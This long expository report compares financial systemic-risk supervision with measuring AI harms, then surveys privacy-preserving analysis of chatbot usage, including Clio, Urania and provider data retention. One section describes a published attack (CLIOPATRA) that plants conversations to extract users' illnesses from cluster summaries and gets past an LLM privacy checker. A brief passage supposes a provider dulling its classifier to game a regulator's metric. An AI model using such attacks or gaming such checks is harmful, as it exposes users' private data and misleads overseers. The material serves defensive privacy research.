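It is a fallacy of composition to conclude that a group is safe because each member is safe. Fire sales, in which many owners have to sell the same asset at once, show how this reasoning fails in banking.

Suppose ten banks each own £100 billion of the same bonds, bought with £95 billion of borrowed money and £5 billion of capital. Each wants its capital to be at least 5% of its assets. The price of the bonds falls by 1%, leaving each bank with £99 billion of assets and £4 billion of capital, or about 4%. To get back to 5%, each bank can hold only £80 billion of bonds, so it sells £19 billion and repays some of its debt.

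Now suppose that every £100 billion of sales lowers the price by another 1%. If only one bank sells, the price falls by 0.19%, the bank loses about £150 million on the bonds it keeps, and its capital ratio recovers to 4.8%. If all ten sell, the price falls by 1.9%, each loses another £1.5 billion, and the ratio drops to 3.2%, further from the target than before they sold anything. If they all sell again to get back to 5%, each will have only about £1 billion of its original £5 billion of capital left, having lost £1 billion to the first fall in price and almost £3 billion to the falls caused by their own sales.

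A supervisor who looked at any one of these banks would approve of the sale. Crockett similarly said that a supervisor would hardly advise a single bank against tightening its lending standards in a recession, even though the recession gets worse if all banks tighten them. Borio calls this kind of risk endogenous, meaning that the banks' own behaviour creates part of it.

### How safer banks can make a crisis more likely

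A fire sale needs a shock to start it, but banks can raise the risk of failing together even in calm times by diversifying their investments. Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, showed that diversification lowers each bank's chance of failure but makes a systemic crisis more likely.

For example, suppose two banks each have £100 to invest and owe their depositors £92. They can choose between two independent assets, and £100 invested in either is equally likely to be worth anything from £90 to £110 after a year. If each bank puts all its money into a different asset, each has a 10% chance of ending up with less than £92 and failing. The chance that both fail is 10% × 10%, or 1%.

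If each bank instead puts half its money into each asset, it fails only when the two values average less than £92, which means their amounts above £90 add up to less than £4. On a graph with one asset on each axis, those outcomes fill a triangle with an area of 8 within a square of 20 × 20 = 400, so the chance is 2%. Each bank is now a fifth as likely to fail. But because the two banks own the same assets, they always fail together, so the chance that both fail has doubled from 1% to 2%.

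| | Each bank buys a different asset | Both banks buy half of each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails | 10% | 2% |
| Chance that exactly one bank fails | 18% | 0% |
| Chance that both fail | 1% | 2% |

Diversification greatly reduces the total number of failures, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much worse a joint failure is than a single one. In this example, the banks should stay different only if losing both harms society more than 18 times as much as losing one. That could be true in banking, because a failed bank's borrowers can go to the other bank, but if both fail there may be nobody left to lend. Deployers deciding whether to share a model face the same trade-off.

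Banks may not choose the best degree of similarity on their own. VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* gives two reasons to expect them to become too similar: a government is more likely to rescue banks that fail together, and no bank counts the risk that its own similarity creates for others. But an earlier paper, Wagner's *Efficient Asset Allocations in the Banking Sector and Financial Regulation* (2009), found in a model that banks can also become too different. They tend to be too similar if joint failures hurt the wider economy, and too different if the main cost is the value lost when banks sell assets to outsiders. A regulator therefore needs to know where the damage would fall before deciding that more variety is better.

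### Measuring and limiting the shared risk

A macroprudential supervisor needs a number for the whole system. One well-known measure is SRISK, which the economists Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle developed. It estimates how much capital a bank would be short of after a severe fall in the whole stock market, for example 40% over six months:

SRISK = k × D − (1 − k) × W × (1 − L)

D is the bank's debt, W is the market value of its shares, L is the fraction of their value the shares would probably lose in the crash, and k is the share of its assets that the bank should have as capital, often 8%. If a bank has debts of £920 billion and its £80 billion of shares lose half their value, it has £40 billion of capital and £960 billion of assets. It needs capital of 8% of £960 billion, or £76.8 billion, so it is £36.8 billion short, as the formula gives. The estimate for the system is the sum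 of the shortfalls of all the banks that have one.

SRISK needs only published accounts and share prices, so academics can calculate it without a supervisor's help. But it has the serious weakness that it falls as share prices rise. If the bank's share price doubled in a boom while its debts and L stayed the same, SRISK would fall from £36.8 billion to zero. Crockett had warned that indicators of risk tend to be lowest near the peak of a boom, when the danger is greatest.

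Supervisors can also test banks against an imagined crisis. In 2009, US authorities applied the same scenario to the 19 largest American banking groups and found that ten needed about $75 billion more capital in total. Testing all the banks at once prevents each from assuming that the others will be fine. But if each bank only calculates its own losses, the test will miss the damage from fire sales, because nobody has worked out how the banks would respond to those losses.

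In 2023 and 2024, the Bank of England asked about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would react to the same market shock, and then compared the answers. Some funds expected to borrow from banks that said they would be unwilling to lend more, so the plans could not all work, even though each was reasonable for the firm that made it.

Regulators limit the risk mainly by requiring more capital. The later work of Borio separates the way risk changes over time from the way it is spread across institutions, and the main capital rules follow the same division:

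- Banks whose failure would do the most damage must have extra capital, from 1% to 3.5% of their assets after an adjustment for risk. The surcharge depends on a bank's size, its links to other firms, how easily others could replace its services, its complexity and its business abroad.
- All banks in a country may have to build up a further buffer when lending grows unusually fast. International guidance starts the buffer when credit, as a percentage of national income, is 2 points above its long-run trend, and raises it to 2.5% of risk-adjusted assets at 10 points. The authorities can cut it in a crisis so that banks can keep lending, as the Bank of England did in March 2020.

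The second rule follows Crockett's advice that banks should build their defences in good times, because nobody can predict when bad times will start.

### Why the reports did not add up

Collecting the data these tools need took much longer than writing the rules. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, its trading partners and their supervisors could not quickly work out who stood to lose money, partly because their records identified its many subsidiaries in different ways. The G20 responded by backing the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code for each company or other organisation that trades. The code lets people match a firm's records across databases without comparing spellings of its name.

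In 2009, the G20 also agreed that firms would report their privately negotiated derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate) to central databases called trade repositories. Firms filed the reports, but supervisors struggled to use them. In 2013, Scott O'Malia, a commissioner at the US derivatives regulator, said his staff could not find the "London Whale" in the data. The nickname referred to a JPMorgan Chase trader whose positions had cost the bank about $6 billion in 2012.

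Authorities told firms to report their contracts before agreeing on how firms should do it. One bank might report a £100 million contract with another, while the second bank reported the same contract in dollars, with a different contract number and a different name for the type of product. A supervisor adding up the reports would then count £200 million. Europe required both sides to report and the United States generally required only one, so an international total also had to allow for different rules. Global guidance on a single number for each contract and a single code for each product did not appear until 2017.

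After the crisis, US regulators required the advisers of large private funds, including hedge funds, to report the funds' risks on a confidential document called Form PF. But the advisers had a lot of freedom in how they measured those risks. For example, an adviser estimating how much a fund could lose on a bad day could choose how bad a day to consider and what method to use. In 2015, Mark Flood and two colleagues at the Office of Financial Research showed that funds with very different risks could therefore submit similar figures. Congress had created the Office in 2010 to collect and standardise financial data, and had given it the power to subpoena firms. But the Office did not require regular reports on one large part of the market for short-term loans between financial firms until 2024.

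A survey asking 5,000 deployers how many people their AI applications had harmed would have the same problem. One deployer might count complaints, another confirmed injuries, and a third only harm to its paying customers, so the total could be large and precise but meaningless. The derivatives reports suggest that an authority should agree on definitions and identifiers before it demands numbers.

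### How financial authorities see AI

The same authorities now worry that AI could cause financial crises. In December 2025, the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board published the report *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*. In it, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) list features of AI that could worsen the known causes of systemic risk in finance, such as firms sharing an exposure or relying on a supplier they can't replace. They rank the difficulty of monitoring AI systems first, followed by the small number of providers and the use of similar models by many firms.

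Cecchetti and colleagues explain that traditional stress tests trace what banks owe each other, so they do a poor job of capturing faults in a model that many banks use. Two banks with no financial dealings with each other could still make the same mistake at the same time. The researchers add that such uniformity is older than AI, since risk managers learn the same theory from the same textbooks and buy software from the same few firms.

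Cecchetti and colleagues propose adjusting capital rules and the mechanisms that halt trading when prices move too fast. They also want financial products that use AI to be labeled, AI providers and users to have a financial stake in the risks they create, and supervisors to have more staff and computing resources. But the main AI developers are outside financial supervisors' authority. A supervisor can tell a bank how to use a model, but normally cannot inspect the model's provider as it would inspect the bank.

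The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the G20, has focused on cyberattacks. Its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors before they met on 31 August 2026. The Board's summary of the letter (FSB, 2026) describes frontier models, the most capable AI models, as increasingly autonomous and able to change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes Bailey's concern that this could damage market-wide confidence because of "highly concentrated third-party service providers". An attack on one such supplier could disrupt many banks at once, including banks that don't use AI.

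According to the press release (FSB, 2026), Bailey wants authorities to support the safe release and deployment of models, and he wants financial firms to make sure that they and their critical suppliers can recover from an attack. PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* reports that he thinks many countries lack effective procedures for managing how companies develop and release frontier models. PYMNTS interprets the letter as a call to make AI developers more responsible for addressing risks before release, instead of relying on banks to contain them later. Neither the letter nor the Board can legally bind developers.

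Danielsson and Uthemann are less confident that better data would reveal the next crisis. A typical developed country has a systemic financial crisis in only one year out of 43, so there are few cases to learn from, and they differ in important details. In 2008, supervisors learned which data mattered only after the crisis had begun. Looking for every possible warning sign would produce a huge number of false alarms.

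They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once an authority uses it to control behaviour. This could easily happen with AI. If a regulator penalised providers whose own classifiers flagged a high rate of conversations as dangerous, a provider could improve its score by making its classifier less sensitive.

### How far the comparison holds

Banking supervision rests on things that authorities mostly lack for AI.

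| What a supervisor needs | Banks | Applications that run on AI models |
|---|---|---|
| A common unit | Money | None that covers injuries, changed opinions and fraud together |
| Access to records | Legal power to demand almost any of them | In most countries, no general power to examine how people use a model |
| A way to see who is connected | Legal Entity Identifiers and reports of large exposures | No standard code for an application or for the model version behind it |
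| Something to absorb losses | Capital | Insurance can pay for some losses, but cannot undo an injury or an election |
| A warning signal outsiders can watch | Share prices | Little beyond complaints, outages and news reports |

A single SRISK for AI cannot be calculated because the harms have no common unit. Bank supervisors can use money to set a loss on mortgages at one bank against a profit on bonds at another, but there is no equivalent way to set the patients a chatbot helped against the voters it misled. An authority could still measure each kind of harm in its own unit, such as hospital admissions for bad medical advice, and set a limit for each. Money was also less reliable than it looked, since banks before 2008 could state the value of their mortgage products to the penny and still be badly wrong about the risk.

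Legal access to data is a more serious gap. Danielsson and Uthemann note that financial authorities can demand almost any of an institution's data, but rules often prevent them from sharing it with each other, sometimes even between departments of the same central bank. An authority with no right to the data would not have it to share.

Harm also spreads differently in the two fields. In the fire sale, each bank's sales lower the price for the others, but a homework tutor's wrong answer doesn't make a pharmacy chatbot more likely to give one. Most accumulated harm from AI is a simple sum, so "grossed up" microprudential data might be good enough to measure it, provided that everyone used the same definitions. The banking comparison fits better where applications depend on the same component, or where AI agents in the same market react to each other's trades.

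Some of the methods need neither a common unit nor access to private conversations. An authority could repeat the Bank of England's exercise with deployers, asking what each would do if its main model became unavailable for a week. If 6,000 of 10,000 deployers planned to switch to the same competitor, and that competitor could take only 1,000, the authority would have found a shared weakness before any failure. The deployers would have to disclose their suppliers and plans, but nothing about their users.

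An authority could also use the capital rules as a guide for deciding where to be strict. It could require more testing and slower releases for a model that many deployers rely on and can't easily replace, even if the model is no more likely to fail than a less popular one. It could also tighten the requirements while use is growing quickly, without waiting for incidents to rise. Both rules would require an estimate of how many applications use each model, but not an agreed measure of harm.

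## How can a model provider study usage without reading conversations?

The provider's own logs are usually the fullest record of how people use a model, but staff can't simply read them, because users tell chatbots about their illnesses and their employers' plans. Tamkin and colleagues add that the reading would be repetitive and sometimes distressing, that competitors could learn from published results, and that people send millions of messages a day, which is a lot to review. Some providers therefore use aggregate usage analysis, in which software sorts and counts the conversations and people see only the results. The best-documented system is Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights.

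### From a conversation to a category

An analyst who uses Clio chooses a sample of conversations and a set of questions to ask about each one. A simple program can answer some questions, such as how many messages a conversation contains. For others, such as what the user wanted, a small version of Claude writes a short answer. Tamkin and colleagues give an example from WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats. A user asked, in rough English, how to reduce the load on a graphics chip while training a language model. Claude summarised this as a request for code or guidance.

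Another model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into clusters. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm starts with k points, assigns each summary to the nearest point, moves each point to the average position of its summaries, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. A large sample can have thousands of clusters.

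A larger version of Claude reads a sample of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and short description. It then groups similar clusters under broader titles to form a hierarchy. The question about the graphics chip went into a cluster on technical guidance for developing language models, which was part of a broader cluster on machine learning. The top-level title was "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields", from which a reader could learn almost nothing about the original question. Analysts can browse the hierarchy and compare clusters by other attributes of the conversations, for example to find topics that are unusually common in Japanese.

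The process is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a run on 100,000 conversations would cost about $49.

The sampling method affects the totals. For some analyses, Tamkin and colleagues sampled Claude's replies and kept the conversation each came from, so longer conversations were more likely to be included. For others, they sampled conversations directly, so each had the same chance. A harm that arises mainly in long conversations would look more common in a sample of replies than in a sample of conversations.

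### How Clio protects privacy

Clio has four layers of protection, at least when Anthropic isn't using it to investigate misuse:

1. Claude leaves private details out of the summary of each conversation.
2. Clio discards any cluster with too few accounts or too few conversations.
3. Claude leaves out private details again when it describes a cluster.
4. A model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

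In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues tested the layers on 5,000 conversations. A model rated the text at each stage from 1 (identifies a person or a very small group) to 5 (identifies no one), and they counted text rated 1 or 2 as private. About 10% of the original conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The rating model had been right on 98% of 1,237 test examples.

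The result for cluster descriptions is weaker than it looks because 5,000 conversations make few clusters. At 100 conversations per cluster, the size Tamkin and colleagues assume in their cost estimate, there would be about 50. Finding no private information in 50 cluster descriptions is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%.

### How accurate the categories are

To test the categories on conversations whose topics they already knew, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 broad topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% expected from random guessing. It was right on 84% of a second set, about subjects such as illegal drugs and violent extremism. The researchers attribute much of the drop to Claude's reluctance to discuss such subjects, which probably also made the test conversations worse. Human reviewers also checked Clio's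 summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate.

These results, all from 2024, come from easier conditions than an assessor would face. Claude both wrote and sorted the synthetic conversations, and Clio had the list of 20 topics in advance, so it didn't have to discover a topic that nobody had thought of. When Clio found its own categories, the researchers judged the results sensible, but only by eye.

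As with OpenAI's mental health classifiers, errors matter most for rare topics. If the 6% of conversations that are misclassified are spread evenly over the 20 topics, each topic gains about 0.3% of all conversations, so a topic that makes up 0.1% of traffic would appear to make up 0.4%.

### What Clio misses

Clio analyses conversations, not what people do afterwards, so a patient who took the wrong dose of a medicine would look the same as one who took the right dose.

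Clio also misses rare events, because it only publishes clusters that meet a minimum size. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a certain kind of dangerous advice. A sample of 250,000 would include about 25 such conversations, too few to form their own published cluster if the minimum were 50. Clio might discard them or merge them into a larger cluster with a harmless title. An analyst who already suspected the problem could search for it with a specific question, but that would give up Clio's main advantage, which is that analysts don't need to know what they are looking for.

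An error at any stage, or a user who disguises a request, could also keep harmful use out of the results, so Clio can't prove that a kind of abuse is absent. The privacy layers may remove legitimate subjects too, such as discussions of some public figures. The findings describe Claude's users, who may differ from those of other models.

### Three outside teams

Until recently, only Anthropic's staff could choose the questions. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that three outside teams had designed their own studies with the tool. It said it believed this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data. A Stanford University lab studied how people divide work with Claude, a University of Oxford lab studied how people feel while using it, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much time Claude saves programmers.

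Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the terms under which independent teams studied Claude use. Each team received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026, but never saw the conversations themselves. Anthropic ran the analyses on its own servers and checked every cluster before releasing it. It could review the teams' work only for user privacy, confidential company information, accuracy, and details that could help people break its rules. The teams could publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic.

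| Team | Source of the conversations | Clusters removed or redacted | Share of conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | 3.33%, not counting one question removed entirely | 3.85% |
| METR | Claude Code, a programming tool | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic says it withheld only details of how users got around its safeguards from the clusters that described misuse. Losing 4% of the conversations would make little difference to a study of office work, but it could matter more to a study of misuse because the missing clusters are not a random selection.

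The teams had real freedom over what to ask, but Anthropic chose three groups it already knew, paid for the analyses and made the final decision on what data to share. Stanford's early results show why outside questions are useful. Earlier research had suggested that people keep consequential tasks, those that affect others or are hard to undo, for themselves. The Stanford team found that people handed such tasks to Claude in more than half of the conversations.

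### How a question can create its own answer

The pilot also revealed a weakness in the method. Claude answers every question about every conversation, even when the conversation contains nothing relevant. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, a question about each user's attitude to running might lead Claude to conclude that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running because they seem to prefer sitting down.

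Grouping conversations this way can make harms look more common than they are. If a researcher asks what Claude did wrong in each of 250,000 conversations, and it did something wrong in only 1% of them, up to 247,500 ordinary conversations may end up in clusters that describe a problem. The cluster descriptions can exaggerate further, because the instructions for writing them favour naming harmful behaviour clearly. Anthropic warns that ordinary legal guidance may appear as "uncredentialed legal advice", and agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". It advises researchers to offer an answer such as "nothing notable", or to use a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations before grouping them.

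Researchers would normally catch such errors by reading some of the conversations, but the privacy rules prevent this. The teams therefore tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that had worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had caused errors in the tool's answers.

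The 2024 accuracy figures apply to the topics of conversations, so they don't settle how far to trust the pilot's results. Tamkin and colleagues did not test questions about Claude's behaviour or a user's emotions, which the Oxford study examined. METR did have an outside check. It compared Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take without AI against the times developers had needed in an earlier study, and the two were correlated.

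Anthropic strongly advises against using Clio's open-ended clusters to measure how common a harm is. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and each conversation goes into only one cluster, although roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. Anthropic recommends classifiers with fixed categories for measuring prevalence. Clio is therefore more useful for deciding which harms to look for than for estimating how many people they affect.

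### Can outsiders identify users from the results?

Before publishing the pilot's data, Anthropic gave the clusters to a privacy research group at Imperial College London, which spent two weeks trying to identify users and identified none. The group linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the description repeated distinctive phrases from the software, but it couldn't connect that project's use to any person or organisation. Anthropic still plans to raise the minimum number of users in a cluster substantially, which would protect privacy better but hide more rare events.

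Simple protections can stop accidental leaks. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted invented email addresses and other traceable text in 3,000 artificial conversations. When the summaries quoted users directly, planted text leaked from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Requiring at least 25 conversations per cluster and automatically removing such text reduced the leaks to zero, but also cut the published clusters from 54 to 32.

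A deliberate attack is harder to stop. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested one on the researchers' own copy of Clio, filled with WildChat conversations and artificial medical ones. The attacker knows a few facts about a person, such as age, gender and one symptom, adds conversations to the data, and tries to learn the person's illness from the published descriptions. The attack revealed the illness in up to 65% of the medical conversations, and nearly every answer it gave was correct. Guessing from the known facts alone would have been right about 22% of the time, with no way to tell which guesses were right.

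The 65% came from a copy of Clio that ran on Alibaba's Qwen models and analysed only 1,000 conversations. With Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions, the figure was about 17%. With 100,000 conversations it fell to 2%, even though the attacker knew five symptoms. Even 2% is serious if those people's medical histories become public.

The researchers also tested Clio's last layer of protection, the model that checks descriptions for private information. Across all the models they tried, the attack extracted the illness from 163 descriptions. The checker passed all of them and gave more than half the best possible score. This weakens the evidence from the 2024 test on 5,000 conversations, which relied on the same kind of checker.

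Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic before the pilot's results came out. Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack would be, acknowledged the general risk, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter limits on access. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that these measures will be enough without a formal guarantee of privacy.

Annamalai and colleagues also argue that the Imperial College audit doesn't rule out their attack. Anthropic had told the auditors to assume that an attacker works only from published data. It considered planted conversations impractical because an outsider wouldn't know a study's questions or dates until it was over. But a researcher in the programme, or an acquaintance of one, could know the questions in advance. Annamalai and colleagues add that malicious actors already send Claude conversations in very large numbers, as Anthropic's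 reports on misuse show.

The attack can succeed only if the victim's conversation is in the sample, however many conversations the attacker plants. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, an attack on a single conversation will fail 999 times in 1,000 for that reason alone. The danger is greater when a study includes most of the conversations of a small group, such as users of a specialised health service.

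### A mathematical guarantee

Clio's protection depends on how well its models follow instructions. Differential privacy, a mathematical standard introduced in 2006, limits what anyone can learn about one record from the published results, whatever they already know. Methods that meet it add carefully chosen randomness, so that the results would be almost as likely without that record in the data.

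Let x and x′ be two sets of conversations that differ by a single conversation, and let M be the process that turns a set into published results. M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results E,

Pr[M(x) is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) is in E] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means a stronger guarantee. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the guarantee fails. Suppose an attacker believes there is a 1% chance that a particular conversation is in the data. Leaving δ aside, the results can raise that to at most about 2.7% if ε is 1, and to at most 60% if ε is 5. Most real attackers would learn less.

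When ε is 1, the process typically changes a simple count by one or two. This hardly affects a cluster of 5,000 conversations, but it can make a cluster of two look empty.

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google, 2025) applies this method to chatbot conversations. The system finds cluster centres with a private version of k-means, adds noise to the cluster sizes, and drops clusters that appear too small. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise to the counts, and passes only the most common keywords to a second model, which writes the cluster's description. The second model never receives a conversation, so it couldn't break the guarantee even if it ignored its instructions.

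This privacy protection makes the results less detailed. Liu and colleagues ran Urania at several strengths of protection on a public set of chats and checked how many of the topics found by a simplified copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's results. In the table, the total ε is the sum of the values for each step, including the choice of keywords. The third column shows the most that one conversation could multiply the attacker's odds.

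| Setting | Total ε | Largest possible increase in the odds | Topics still found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | No limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 24 million times | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 1.2 million times | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 3,000 times | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 150 times | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest, partly because the private version of k-means found fewer usable centres. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which kinds of conversation had disappeared. Since noise affects small groups most, an assessor looking for uncommon harms will probably lose those first.

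The remaining descriptions weren't necessarily worse. A model that compared the two systems' descriptions preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time, although it rated both systems' descriptions below 1.4 out of 5 on average.

Urania's guarantee covers one conversation, but most people have many. If the limit for each conversation is e^1, or about 2.7, the combined limit for someone with ten conversations is e^10, or about 22,000. Someone who discusses the same illness every week needs a guarantee that covers all their conversations, which Liu and colleagues describe as an open problem.

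Annamalai and colleagues tested their attack on Urania, which one of them also worked on, with ε set to 25, a setting they say is normally too weak for real use. Between 15% and 51% of the attacker's answers were correct, depending on the model, compared with 100% against Clio. Some noise therefore helps in practice even when the formal guarantee is almost meaningless. But they say that the systems Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have used to study real conversations all lack a formal guarantee.

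### What other providers do

OpenAI's largest published study of usage is *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper that David Deming of Harvard co-wrote. According to Harvard, it covers about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, and no member of the research team saw the content of users' messages. Software first removed identifying details. Models then sorted the messages with five classifiers, one with 333 possible labels. To compare usage with people's jobs and education, the researchers used a "data clean room". United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* describes this as a secure environment that ran only pre-approved queries and returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

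The main difference from Clio is that OpenAI's researchers chose the categories in advance. Fixed categories make it easier to check the labels against human judgement and to track rates from month to month. Annamalai and colleagues acknowledge that fixed categories also make private details less likely to appear in the results, though they think rare combinations of labels could still expose someone. But fixed categories can't reveal a use that nobody anticipated. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study with the same main title, analysed donated conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It used the providers' categories to make its results comparable with theirs, and open clustering to find uses specific to each country.

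Annamalai and colleagues also describe the systems of two other providers. Microsoft used a method similar to Clio to study health conversations with its Copilot assistant. It automatically removed private details, summarised the conversations, then grouped them into clusters and named the clusters. Google's ATLAS removes details such as health information and financial records, then summarises each conversation in two steps to assign it to categories. Annamalai and colleagues think an attack like theirs could work on both systems and on OpenAI's, but they haven't tested it on any of them.

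An assessor couldn't simply add these companies' figures together. Suppose someone sends nine messages about a spreadsheet and one about chest pain in one conversation. A provider that counts messages would record one medical message in ten, while one that gives each conversation a single label would probably record none. As with the derivatives reports, authorities would have to agree on a common unit for the totals to be meaningful.

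OpenAI has also tried to connect conversations with how people feel. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), researchers showed heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode a survey inside the application. They ran automatic classifiers on these users' conversations and matched the results to the survey answers through each user's identifier, without anyone reading the text. Clio's published clusters can't support such a study because they contain no link to individual users. To learn what happened to people after they used its model, a provider therefore has to keep track of who they are, at least until it has matched the records.

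## What use lies outside the provider's view, and who else can measure it?

Aggregate usage analysis covers only the conversations that a provider keeps and decides to study. Much AI use falls outside those conversations, including some of the use most likely to cause harm.

### Who is missing from the published studies

People on ChatGPT's consumer plans sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, according to *How People Use ChatGPT*, OpenAI's working paper from that year. The total is exact, but the breakdown by topic comes from a sample. The sample excludes users on Business, Enterprise and Education plans, users who opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, users who gave their age as under 18, and anyone who wasn't logged in. It also excludes deleted conversations and banned accounts. Some of these omissions protect privacy, but an assessor who relied on the sample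 would miss children and the people OpenAI had already caught breaking its rules.

Anthropic's published studies have come to cover more kinds of use. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues reported only on the free and Pro versions of the consumer chatbot. For safety investigations, Anthropic also analysed some traffic from developers who connect directly to Claude's API, the interface that lets other software use the model. It exempted certain customers, including trusted organisations with which it had agreed to store nothing. In September 2025, Anthropic published its first analysis of a large part of the direct API traffic, and the June 2026 edition of its usage report (Anthropic, 2026) also covers the programming tool Claude Code. Companies that reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud use a separate channel, as PPC Land noted about the March edition. Anthropic left business and API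 customers out of its pilot with outside researchers.

### Customers whose data the provider doesn't keep

Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider keeps neither the prompt nor the reply after answering a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes this arrangement for eligible API customers, with an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse. Customers who want zero retention often handle medical or financial records, so their applications may be among those where a wrong answer does the most damage.

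In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew the option for its most capable models. *Covered Models* lists six of them, all versions of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and sets a default minimum of 30 days' retention on every platform that offers them. Data stored for customers on Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud stay there, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Anthropic wants to catch, for example, an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through.

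Anthropic's rule requiring data logs was unpopular with customers, as the company had expected. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a report in which Anthropic wrote that the rule would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. In August, OpenAI instead previewed Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across a customer's stored conversations and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of any problem.

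Anthropic then designed a similar system, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud account. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that an early version was due in late November 2026. The cloud company runs Anthropic's software in occasional 15-minute scans. The customer gets the details of anything suspicious, while Anthropic gets an alert but cannot open the data. Until the system is widely available, eligible customers can use the Fable models in their internal applications without data retention. Each customer's existing terms still apply to Anthropic's other models.

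OpenAI is also testing Private Inference, which would hide prompts and replies from the company even while its model processes them. According to the Russian article *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), the computation takes place in isolated hardware. Neither company's announcements give the share of its traffic that runs on zero-retention terms.

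How much a provider can see therefore depends on what it wants to know.

| What the provider wants to know | Which use it can examine |
|---|---|
| Is this request dangerous? | Nearly everything it serves, because classifiers check requests as they arrive |
| Do these requests add up to an attack? | Traffic that somebody stores; if the customer stores it, the provider may get only an alert |
| What do people use the model for? | Mostly consumer conversations and direct API traffic |
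| What happened afterwards? | Nothing, unless users mention it later or answer a survey |

The new systems mainly help with the second question. Anthropic's system looks for serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for stolen passwords. A hospital chatbot that gave slightly wrong advice to many patients would probably not trigger an alert. In principle, the same software could return a count of conversations by topic, which would reveal much less than the conversations themselves. But the announcements describe only alerts.

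### Other companies' models

OpenRouter passes its customers' requests to hundreds of models, which gives the company an unusual view of use across providers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that models with published weights handled about a third of OpenRouter's traffic by late 2025, measured in tokens, which are pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. Chinese models with published weights rose from as little as 1.2% of weekly traffic in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Their developers see only the traffic they host themselves, and OpenRouter's count also leaves out copies run on private machines.

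Even providers that host all their own models see only their share of the market. *How People Use ChatGPT* cites a report that ChatGPT had more than ten times as many visitors as Claude in April 2025, so a complete analysis of Claude's visitors that month would have covered less than a tenth of the two services' combined visitors.

People also use the services differently. About 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned computer programming, whereas Anthropic had reported that about a third of work-related Claude conversations did. Games and role-play made up 0.4% of ChatGPT messages, while games, role-play and storytelling together made up more than half of the tokens that OpenRouter's customers used on models with published weights. The units differ, since a role-play session may use far more tokens than a quick question, but the gap is too wide for one provider's mix of uses to represent another's.

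### What a partial view can establish

Suppose an observer covers a share c of all use and finds harm in a share p of what it covers. It has then found harm in c × p of all use. The unseen share, 1 − c, might contain no harm or nothing but harm, so

cp ≤ true rate ≤ cp + (1 − c)

If c is 60% and p is 0.1%, the true rate lies between 0.06% and about 40%. The economist Charles Manski has long argued that researchers with missing data should start with a range like this before adding assumptions to narrow it.

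The gap between the two limits is always 1 − c, so a provider that analysed a billion more of its own conversations would still have a gap of 40 percentage points. Nobody thinks 40% of conversations are harmful, but an observer who reports a figure near 0.1% is making an assumption about use it hasn't seen.

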